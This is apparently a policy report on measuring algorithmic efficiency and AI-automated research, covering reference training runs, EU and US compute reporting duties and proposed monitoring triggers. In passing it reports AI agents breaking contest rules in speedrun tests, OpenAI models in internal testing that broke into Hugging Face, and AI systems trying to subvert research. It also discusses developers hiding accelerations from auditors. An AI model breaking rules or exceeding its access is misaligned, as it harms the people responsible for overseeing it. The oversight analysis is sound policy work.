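| Target | Compute a year ago | Compute now | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 10^21 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP | 4x |
| Higher | 10^23 FLOP | 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP | 8x |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* defines the efficiency gain as a function of compute, f(C), so that the new methods need only C / f(C) to match what the old ones achieved with C. In these terms, the report gives two points, f(10^21) = 4 and f(10^23) = 8. The gain doubled when compute rose 100-fold, so at least some of the new methods give larger gains at larger scale.

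The same figures show that extra compute now raises capability more than it used to. Reaching the higher target used to take 100 times as much compute as reaching the lower one, and now takes 50 times as much. If capability rises with the logarithm of compute, as in the earlier estimates, the gain from each doubling of compute has grown by about 18% over this range. An outsider who assumed that this gain had stayed the same would misjudge how much the next large run could achieve.

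The choice of scale also affects whether hardware or algorithms appears more important. If the developer's training compute grew 5x over the year, algorithms would account for 46% of the logarithmic growth in effective compute with a gain of 4x, and 56% with a gain of 8x. Neither share necessarily applies to the developer's largest models. At 10^27 FLOP, the gain would be 32x if it kept doubling with every 100-fold rise in compute, but 8x if it stopped growing at 10^23 FLOP. A further run with a target that took 10^24 FLOP a year ago could help distinguish these cases, because the gain there would be about 11x in the first case and 8x in the second.

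Other combinations would suggest different explanations. Gains of 4x at both scales would mean the methods help about equally throughout the range. A gain of 4x at the lower target and 1.5x at the higher one would suggest that the developer had found methods that mainly help small models, or had tuned its methods to the lower target. If there were no gain at the lower target and 8x at the higher one, a monitor that tested only the lower target would miss the improvement.

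Competitors could learn from these ratios, for example, that a developer has a method that improves with scale, but not what the method is. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of efficiency figures as low to moderate, and that of an industry average as lower still. Developers may consider the figures more sensitive than that, since Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of the company's algorithmic progress. Developers could give the ratios to a government in confidence, as with the compute reports.

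### How a reference run could mislead

Developers could tune their methods to the target. This may already have happened in the speedrun, whose records imply a 6.8x gain between 2019 and 2023, compared with the 2.85x predicted from Gundlach's controlled experiments. He suspects that tuning to the contest explains part of the difference. To limit such tuning, the developer could submit its code before an auditor chooses the exact target and model size from a known range. The developer could still tune for the whole range, but that would be harder and would probably produce more useful methods.

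AI agents make tuning easier, but they don't always follow the rules. In Prime Intellect's tests on a version of the speedrun, staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes because agents had broken the contest's rules. In the METR (2026) agent tests mentioned earlier, the best two of six AI models improved the already heavily tuned March 2026 record by only about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. Those tests didn't include the newest models, and a new reference task would offer many more easy gains, so a government should give little weight to the first interval between runs.

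METR's test also shows why developers should repeat their runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR ran the final code again. Anyone who tries many versions and keeps the best score will pick some lucky results. Developers should rerun the chosen version from several random starting points and report the average, including any runs that missed the target.

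A developer that wanted to hide an acceleration could withhold its best methods from the reference run. Auditors could compare the reference code with the code for its latest large run and ask the developer to justify any difference. They could also check the result against released models. Suppose the developer reports a 2x gain in algorithmic efficiency and 5x more training compute, so effective compute has grown 10x. At about 10 ECI points for each tenfold increase, its new model should score roughly 10 points higher. If it scores 15 points higher, effective compute has apparently grown about 32x, which leaves a factor of 3.2 unexplained. The gap could come from a hidden method, post-training, better data or errors in the index.

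Conversely, a developer could make its later progress look faster by deliberately starting from a weak baseline. If the original code is kept, auditors could rerun it to check the old compute figure. That would not show whether the developer left out better methods it had at the time, so auditors would also need to compare the first reference run with the production code of that date.

Some gains will appear only at frontier scale, so smaller reference runs will miss them even if the developer is honest. After each large training run, the developer could use its own scaling curves to estimate how much compute last year's methods would have needed to reach the same loss. This would extend the measurement to the scale that matters most, but the figure for the old methods would be an extrapolation.

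Even that estimate could miss methods whose main benefit is to make larger models possible. Gundlach argues that much of the work on attention software and on splitting training across chips is of this kind.

Test data can also leak into training data, especially when both are public. To prevent this, an auditor could replace the test text at each date with text written after the developer had fixed its training data. The new text might be easier or harder to predict, so the auditor would first score the saved model from the previous run on it and use that loss as the target. The comparison may still favor the new model if the developer's own training data is more recent than last year's, because the new model will have seen more writing about the events in the test text. The run on the fixed public dataset doesn't have this problem.

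Cost is the easiest objection to answer at the scales in the example. At the prices and utilisation that Denain and Wu assumed, 10^23 FLOP costs about $120,000 to $560,000. Twelve runs of that size, enough to try four compute budgets three times each, would cost at most $7 million, less than 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Staff time and tuning would add to the cost, and smaller developers would have to be exempted or asked for only the cheaper run. But a single run at Grok 4's scale would cost $600 million to $2.8 billion, so no government could reasonably demand one just to measure efficiency.

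## What developers must report to governments now

None of the AI laws adopted by December 2026 appears to require a reference training run. The European Union can obtain training compute figures for the largest models, but only in confidence. US state laws mostly produce safety plans and incident reports, and federal policy relies on a voluntary accord. A government trying to separate hardware gains from algorithmic gains would want developers to report the compute used in the final training run, the split of compute between training, experiments and inference, and a measure of algorithmic efficiency.

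### Notification in the European Union

The EU AI Act regulates companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In 2024, that much training cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

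The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The European Commission's *Article 52* page also provides for a public list of systemic-risk models. The list names the models but does not show how much compute each one took.

The Commission expects a compute figure to two significant digits and an explanation of how the developer arrived at it. Developers plan large runs well in advance, so they are supposed to estimate the total before training starts. A notification may therefore describe a planned run rather than a finished one.

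Besides the final run, the figure includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data the developer throws away. If a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. This avoids one error described earlier, in which moving compute into synthetic data looks like an algorithmic gain. But the figure leaves out failed experiments, exploratory research and the training of a teacher model used for distillation, so a developer could triple its experiment compute without changing the number it reports.

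Estimates may be off by up to 30%. If two reports show fivefold growth in compute, the true growth could be anywhere from 2.7x to 9.3x. In the earlier example, where the new model's capability was equivalent to 26 times more compute, the inferred algorithmic gain would be between 2.8x and 9.8x instead of 5.3x. These ranges are the worst case, because errors that were consistent across both reports would cancel out. Even so, they compare well with outside estimates for closed models.

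### The technical file

Developers must also keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model. The European Commission's *Article 53* page says they have to give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, when the office asks. Many developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply, and its *Model Documentation Form* lists what they should record. Several items bear on the split between hardware and algorithms:

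| Item | Detail available to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant digits |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip |
| Model size and training data | Number of parameters and tokens, to two significant digits |
| Energy used in training | Megawatt-hours, if the developer can estimate them |
| Inference compute | FLOP for a standard task, such as generating 100,000 tokens |

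The AI Office could use these figures to check the reported compute against both the operation count and the hardware used, and to calculate utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess. For example, a run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP that took 700,000 H100-days used about 40% of the chips' peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. If the developer's next run reached 50%, the office could attribute that part of the improvement to better use of the chips.

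The inference figure shows how much compute a model needs for one task, but not how many copies the developer runs or whether it uses them to serve customers or do research.

The AI Office receives the form only when it asks for it. Each request must state its purpose and cover only what the office strictly needs for its task. To build up a series of data across models, the office would therefore have to make a new request for each one. National authorities can see training compute only to the nearest power of ten. The information is confidential by law, and the public has no right to see it.

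Checking the figures against each other would catch careless mistakes, but a developer could supply false figures that are consistent. A study for the Commission's research centre, *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses how hard it is to verify declared training runs and to find undeclared ones.

The Commission can standardise how developers measure compute and change the list of required documentation as technology develops, but it seems to have other priorities. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 but put off work on energy reporting and the criteria for systemic risk.

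### The Commission's power to ask for more

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Article 91* allows it to request the documentation above and any further information it needs to assess compliance.

In late August, the European Commission first used its power under the EU AI Act to request information from AI developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed the move to a news outlet. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed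 summaries of their training data. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. None of these accounts mentions compute or efficiency.

The Commission could ask how a developer divides its compute only if it needed the answer to assess compliance. It might have a good argument that it does, because developers of systemic-risk models must assess the risks of those models, and such an assessment would be hard to judge without knowing how quickly the next model will improve. But a developer could reply that how it divides its compute concerns the company rather than any particular model.

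The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* might produce some of this evidence indirectly. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers of the most advanced models should assess and manage risks. Developers that sign up must keep detailed records of this work for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They publish only high-level summaries, and only where needed to reduce risks. Old records could help an investigator work out when a speedup began, if the developer measured it at the time.

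### Models that stay inside the company

Three unreleased models considerably strengthened the case for a speedup in METR's assessment of Anthropic. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act would cover such models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

A Chinese legal commentary, 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), calls this a structural gap. It points out that the OpenAI models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 were in internal testing and not intended for release. Whether the Act's duties applied to them is open to interpretation.

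The Commission takes a broader view of models headed for the market. It treats a model's life as starting with the large pre-training run, and it can expect a notification before training ends. This helps with models whose release is delayed, but much less with models that a developer builds only to speed up its own research, which matter most for detecting AI R&D automation.

### State laws in the United States

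California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a short report on matters such as its intended uses. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

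These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports are public.

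The quarterly summary is the part of SB 53 most relevant here because it covers catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. But the law defines that risk by outcomes such as mass deaths, help with weapons and loss of control, so a developer could describe it in full without disclosing its compute or its rate of progress. The release report shows only that a model passed 10^26 FLOP, so the actual figure could be 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times that.

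New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian law and uses the same compute threshold. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. The Act does not require them to report how much training compute they use, how it is divided or how efficient it is.

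Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, lists both development and deployment among the activities it regulates. However, 虎嗅网 observes that the main disclosure duties in the state laws still depend on deployment, and that the laws reach training only indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly third-party audits. Auditors may see far more than the public does, but they need not measure a company's algorithms to check whether it follows its safety plan.

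### From a federal reporting rule to a voluntary accord

US federal policy once came closer to collecting hardware data. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. The reports were to cover training activities, security measures and safety test results.

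Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the location and total computing power of each one. The threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations a second, about that of 100,000 H100 chips running 16-bit arithmetic. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

With a full set of those reports, the government would have known about planned runs and cluster sizes, but not how developers divided the clusters' time. It would also have had no measure of efficiency.

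In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its reported terms do not include giving the government compute or efficiency figures.

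### What each duty yields

| Duty | Final-run compute | Split of compute | Algorithmic efficiency | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | Yes, combined with private synthetic data | No | No | The names of the models |
| EU technical documentation | Yes, on request | No | No, but it helps analysts estimate it | Nothing |
| EU information requests | Yes | Only if needed to assess compliance | Only if needed to assess compliance | Nothing by right |
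| California SB 53 | Only that it exceeds 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Safety frameworks and release reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Only that it exceeds 10^26 FLOP | No | No | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois SB 315 | No known requirement | No known requirement | No known requirement | Mainly disclosures at deployment |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Partly, through reports on training plans | No | No | Nothing |
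| White House accord | No | No | No | No compute figures |

The Commission is therefore the best placed of these governments to estimate efficiency. It could combine confidential compute figures with public capability scores and use much the same method as Ho and colleagues, but with far less error in the compute figures. It would still have to wait for models to appear, and could not tell whether faster progress came from more experiments or from AI researchers. Anthropic's prospectus already gives the public more information about the split of compute than any of these AI laws would.

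### Why FLOP thresholds weaken

A compute threshold is useful for monitoring only while compute is a good guide to capability. Suppose training a model takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If algorithmic efficiency then improves fourfold, another developer can train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, and does not have to notify anyone. A fourfold gain takes about 15 months if efficiency improves 3x a year, or about seven months at Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year.

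The catch-up rate is the better guide for a capability that someone has already reached. At Scher's estimate of 20x a year, the compute needed to train a model as capable as Grok 4 (about 5 × 10^26 FLOP) would fall below the American threshold of 10^26 after about six months and below the European one after 16. At 2x a year, the low end of his range, it would take more than two years to fall below the American threshold and more than five to fall below the European one.

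The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, but it first has to know that the model exists and is capable enough. Distillation makes this harder, since the teacher model's compute does not count toward the threshold.

Growing training budgets are pushing ordinary models above the threshold. The experts who drafted the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties, according to a statement in *AI Act Documents* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

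The Commission would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow to single out the most advanced models, but lower it as methods improve to keep covering models with a given dangerous capability. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, the threshold would have to fall to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It would then also cover many weaker models from less efficient developers.

Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission describes the threshold as under review. The Commission would need to know how fast algorithms are improving to adjust the threshold for them, but no current reporting duty provides that figure.

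Leading developers are less likely to fall below the threshold, because their largest runs exceed it many times over. If a company kept its final run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP while its methods became four times as efficient, it would still have to notify the Commission of each new model. It would report the same compute as before, and the notification would not show that its algorithms had improved.

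## Which reporting duties would reveal a shift to software-led acceleration

Current law gives no government a measure of a developer's algorithmic efficiency or a full account of how the developer divides its compute. In 2026, researchers at four organisations described what developers could report. A government would need only about four numbers from their long lists to notice that a developer's progress had sped up and to tell whether the cause was larger training runs, more experiments or AI systems doing research.

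### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed list comes from Chan and colleagues at GovAI, a research institute. They rate each of their 14 metrics by how easily companies could collect it and how commercially sensitive it is. Besides algorithmic efficiency, the metrics include the division of compute, how researchers spend their time, the number of researchers, and compute's share of research spending. Companies would track the metrics, and governments would set up systems to receive some of them confidentially. The four they suggest for governments are the division of compute, compute's share of spending, AI's role in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research. They do not include algorithmic efficiency in the four, although they rate it as less sensitive than the division of compute.

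*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the US think tank Institute for Progress, makes 23 recommendations. It recommends that developers publish how fast their models are improving, a breakdown of that progress in units of effective compute, their actual use of compute, and the gap between their internal and public models, but it opposes a legal duty to publish any of this. It would limit legal duties to protecting whistleblowers and disclosing risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

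Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop in July 2025 for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The resulting report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), lists seven signs of automation that a company could disclose. It marks two as both especially valuable and especially easy to collect: measurements of research progress, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed training loss, and the impressions of the company's own researchers. It marks the division of research spending as neither.

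Leading developers do not systematically report the share of research that AI has automated, the compute spent on experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, RAND, 2026).

Fist and colleagues also describe two bills before the US Congress. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on any internal model that, "when unprompted", has shown it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The Indian Express reports that people at Anthropic still control the research, so this wording would probably exclude much of the present speedup there.

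### Three causes of the same rise in capability

In the worked example, a developer's training compute grows 5x a year and its algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, so effective compute grows 15x. Suppose effective compute grows 45x in one year instead. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 10 points to a capability index, the developer's best model gains about 16.5 points rather than 11.8.

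This could have happened because the final run's training compute grew 15x while methods improved at their usual pace. Or compute may have grown 5x, as before, while efficiency grew 9x, either because researchers ran many more experiments or because AI systems did much of the research.

On a logarithmic scale, growth of 9x a year is twice the old rate of 3x a year. In Greenblatt's formula, research compute has an exponent of 0.45 and labour an exponent of 0.55. Increasing experiment compute to about 4.7 times its usual level, or 2^(1/0.45), could therefore double the rate on its own. AI alone could also double it by multiplying effective research labour by about 3.5. In the table, "on trend" means that a figure grew as it did in earlier years.

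| Reported figure | Larger training run | More experiments | AI research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of the best internal model | +16.5 points | +16.5 points | +16.5 points |
| Growth in final-run compute | 15x | 5x | 5x |
| Efficiency gain in the reference run | 3x | 9x | 9x |
| Experiment compute | On trend | 4.7 times the trend | On trend |
| Compute for research inference | On trend | On trend | Far above trend |
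| Staff time | Little change | More time on running and analysing experiments | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI |
| AI's share of research work | Little change | Little change | Higher |

Staff time and AI's share of the work both change in the last case, but neither measures speed. A company might give AI a lot of work that was never slowing it down. A small rise in AI's share can also produce a large speedup. If AI did a share s of a project instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Raising s from 50% to 60% would increase the speedup from 2x to 2.5x, while raising it from 90% to 95% would increase it from 10x to 20x. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that automating the last bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics.

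Compute's share of research spending is easier to collect because companies already keep these accounts. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) suggested a version of this measure to the US government, the ratio of compute to labour spending in research. But the measure cannot distinguish between spending on a larger training run, more experiments or AI researchers. If a developer spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on staff, compute's share is 75%. Another $2 billion of compute raises it to 80%, whichever of the three it pays for. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and suggest reading the figure together with the division of compute.

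### The smallest useful set

A government that knew only capability scores and final-run compute could tell when a larger training run explained a rise in capability and when better methods must explain it, but not where those methods came from. If developers also reported experiment compute, the government could tell when more experiments had produced the better methods. It could infer the contribution of AI labour only by ruling out larger training runs and more experiments, which would not distinguish AI labour from a burst of hiring or an unusually good idea from a person. Reporting the compute used to run AI models for research would provide direct evidence that AI was doing more of the work.

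The smallest set that separates the causes is therefore:

- capability scores that include unreleased models,
- final-run compute,
- experiment compute, and
- compute for research inference.

The last three would come from the quarterly compute report described earlier. Headcount is easy to add because personnel departments already record it, and it would help rule out hiring as the cause of an acceleration.

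The government should also ask for a reference run, because it would measure efficiency far more precisely than a calculation from compute growth. Dividing the 45x growth in effective compute by the 5x growth in training compute gives the same ninefold efficiency gain, but this method is unreliable because the two possible rises in capability differ by only 4.7 points. If each score has an error of about 2 points, that difference is only 1.7 standard errors when a monitor compares one pair of models.

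None of the longer lists fully covers this set. Chan and colleagues separate experiments from internal inference but do not ask specifically for the scores of unreleased models. Fist and colleagues ask for those scores, but their example compute breakdown has a single line for research outside training, which could combine compute for experiments with compute for AI research agents. They also ask for figures on AI use in research but do not specify a unit. The CSET list separates spending on AI agents from other compute, but in dollars, so price changes could look like changes in use.

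In real cases, research labour and experiment compute will usually both grow. If both doubled, the rate of algorithmic improvement would also double under Greenblatt's formula. The report would then show a rise in both experiments and research inference, which Tadepalli suspects is the situation at Anthropic. The government could see that both inputs had grown, but not how much each had contributed, because that depends on the formula's exponents, which no company report can supply.

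The RAND figure for compute spent on AI-directed experiments would help here, because if AI agents had designed most of the additional experiments, that would support the view that AI created the demand for more chips. Developers would need a category for joint work, since a researcher may pick one of ten experiments that a model suggests and then change half of it. Because such work is hard to classify, the figure would be a poor basis for a legal threshold, though still a useful supplement in an investigation.

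### How often to report, and on which models

If a change has to last a full quarter before it stands out, and developers file their reports one month after each quarter ends, a government would learn of the change four to seven months after it began. If reports were yearly and the change had to last a full reporting year, the delay would be 13 to 25 months.

Public scores would reveal the roughly 1.4x speedup in this example after about 14 months, and quarterly reports would reveal it in half that time or less. If the rate of capability growth doubled, public scores could reveal the change in about seven months, so quarterly reports would save less time and would mainly help by showing the cause.

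Repeating the reference run more often would not help in the same way. If efficiency growth jumps from 3x to 9x a year, two successive half-yearly gains differ by about 4.5 standard errors in the earlier calculation. Quarterly gains would differ by only about 2.2 standard errors, because the difference is half as large on a logarithmic scale and the measurement error stays the same. Half-yearly runs are a reasonable choice, with an extra run if the compute report shows something unusual.

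Reports should also cover unreleased models. Toner and colleagues list the gap between internal and public models among the easier figures to collect. They add that the gap might widen because a company that gains a competitive advantage from automating its research may keep its best model to itself for longer.

The rule needs a clear starting point, or a developer could leave out its best model by calling it unfinished. It could apply once a model accounts for, say, 5% of the company's research inference. The developer would then report the model's scores and the date staff first used it. A government could convert the gap between the best internal model and the best public one into time. If frontier capability rises 15 points a year and the internal model is 5 points ahead, the public model is about four months behind.

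### When a report should lead to an inspection

Any trigger will sometimes go off when nothing has changed. Suppose a real speedup has a 10% chance of happening in a given half-year, and the government watches two indicators, the reference run and research inference. Each would catch 80% of real speedups and raise a false alarm in 10% of half-years without one. If their errors are independent, the choice of rule for combining them makes a large difference.

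| Rule for raising an alarm | Real speedups caught | False alarms when nothing has changed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen indicator | 80% | 10% | 47% |
| Either indicator | 96% | 19% | 36% |
| Both indicators | 64% | 1% | 88% |

These rates are illustrative, and the errors may not be independent. For example, a company that switched to a new type of chip might misreport both figures. Still, the rates support a two-stage response. A change in either indicator would lead to written questions and perhaps another reference run. A change in both, or a poor answer to the questions, would lead to an inspection with access to internal records.

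METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of how much labor an inspection takes. It required roughly six person-months, plus time from Anthropic's staff. A leading developer can spare that much time for a false alarm, provided that training and releases continue during the inspection.

A late alarm could be much worse. If the rate of capability growth in the worked example doubled, effective compute would grow 225x a year instead of 15x. The developer would have about twice the effective compute that the old trend predicted after three months, and nearly eight times as much after nine. METR described a similar trade-off in testing for dangerous capabilities. Holding up a harmless system delays its benefits, while finding a dangerous capability late leaves it unsecured for longer.

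An alarm that automatically restricts research should require stronger evidence than one that triggers an inspection, because a false alarm would disrupt useful research. Fist and colleagues, for example, propose setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff towards safety work or towards wider use of existing models. None of the four basic figures shows whether a faster pace is dangerous.

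A trigger based on reported figures would also depend less on a company's judgement of its own progress. That matters because METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July.

### Who should see the figures

Each possible recipient could check different things.

| Recipient | What it could receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Growth rates, after a delay | Rivals can read them too |
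| A regulator | The full quarterly report | Outsiders cannot check its conclusions |
| An embedded evaluator | Job records, code and interviews | It may depend on the company for access and permission to publish |

Fist and colleagues generally favour public disclosure, except of particularly sensitive information. They argue that most leading developers in the United States and China already understand the general relationships between resources and capability, so publishing these would give away little. For figures about a single company, they mainly argue that the public interest outweighs commercial sensitivity. That is a judgement about priorities, and rivals might still learn something from the figures.

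Chan and colleagues suggest combining some figures into industry totals or averages, which would protect individual companies but could hide the change a government wants to find. If five developers each improve efficiency 3x a year and one speeds up to 9x, their geometric mean rises only from 3x to about 3.7x. A regulator therefore needs the figures for each company, although an average is useful for public information.

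The workshop report describes a two-tier system in which the government receives detailed information and the public receives a more general version. Participants disagreed about how much to publish and how much to require by law. This system suits the figures discussed here fairly well, because most of the public's questions are about growth rates rather than chip counts.

An evaluator inside the company can learn things that a reporting form would not show the public or a regulator. The evaluator can ask researchers why they ran more experiments and check whether a job labelled as training was in fact training. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish writes that reviewers with more access get a clearer picture. He adds that METR's assessment was separate from the work of the embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic has committed to accept.

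McCandlish's concern about helping rivals go faster is a serious argument for limiting what such evaluators publish. Even a few ratios could help rivals somewhat. If they learned that a developer's efficiency growth had tripled after it moved chips to AI research agents, they would have a strong reason to do the same, even without knowing its methods. The disclosure could then spread the acceleration to other developers.

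But when a report is heavily redacted, the public has to trust its conclusion without seeing the evidence. METR says some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what the company wanted removed. Outsiders still don't even know the growth rate of experiment compute, which bears directly on Tadepalli's dispute with METR.

A government could reduce this problem by deciding before an assessment begins which results the company may not redact. These could include the yearly growth of final-run compute, experiment compute and research inference, along with the gain in the reference run. The evaluator would send the regulator the exact figures immediately and publish rounded figures after six months or a year. Rivals could still learn something from the published figures, but they would get them later and without a description of the methods. The public would also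 wait longer for the evidence, although the evaluator could publish its overall conclusion at once.

The regulator would also need people who could understand the full report. Fist and colleagues recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main office for testing AI. They would also let it place staff inside AI companies. A government evaluator would depend less on a company's goodwill, though people who distrust the government would be more suspicious of it.

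### Objections to new duties

Some people see AI-assisted research as an ordinary extension of existing tools. Toner and colleagues liken this to seeing AI as the next step after modern programming languages, which replaced machine code. Engineers have long used software to build better software, so a duty to report every such use as a warning sign would cover almost everything an AI company does. For example, models already grade answers and filter training data on a huge scale without choosing what to research.

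This is a good objection to making developers report every use of AI or get permission for it, but it has less force against making them report totals. Chan and colleagues think leading companies probably already track their compute closely, and that software could sort the jobs into categories. Time tracking would be much more intrusive, because the proposed software would classify what appears on researchers' screens. A government could leave it out, since it isn't needed to separate the three causes.

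Legal duties could also make companies less open in other ways. Some workshop participants with government experience spoke well of companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements might give company lawyers more control over what staff share, and that legal rules could soon be out of date. Informal requests and voluntary partnerships avoid these problems.

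However, the same report explains that voluntary information is patchy because companies may lack a reason to collect it, may consider it sensitive, or may choose figures that attract investors. A developer whose research has suddenly accelerated has an especially strong commercial reason not to disclose it. Chan and colleagues add that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention, so even a compulsory report would need outside checks. The most practical compromise may be to require the few figures that separate the three causes and keep the rest voluntary. The law could name those figures and leave their detailed definitions to guidance that officials can update.

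Critics can also argue that efficiency figures measure the wrong thing. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a benchmark score of 50% takes less and less compute to reach while the best score stays at 75%. Capability scores would show this plateau, so efficiency gains alone should not trigger restrictions. Capability scores have limits too, since models that quickly improve at AI research may still need a lot of new data, or slow trial and error, before they can do much in other fields.

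People disagree most deeply about what the figures would predict. Those who expect an intelligence explosion can treat each obstacle as temporary, while those who expect a plateau can argue that AI has so far automated only the easiest tasks. Toner and colleagues concede that new data may not settle this argument. A government can require reports before it is settled, because both sides could accept that a company's efficiency growth had risen from 3x to 9x a year and still disagree about whether it would rise again.
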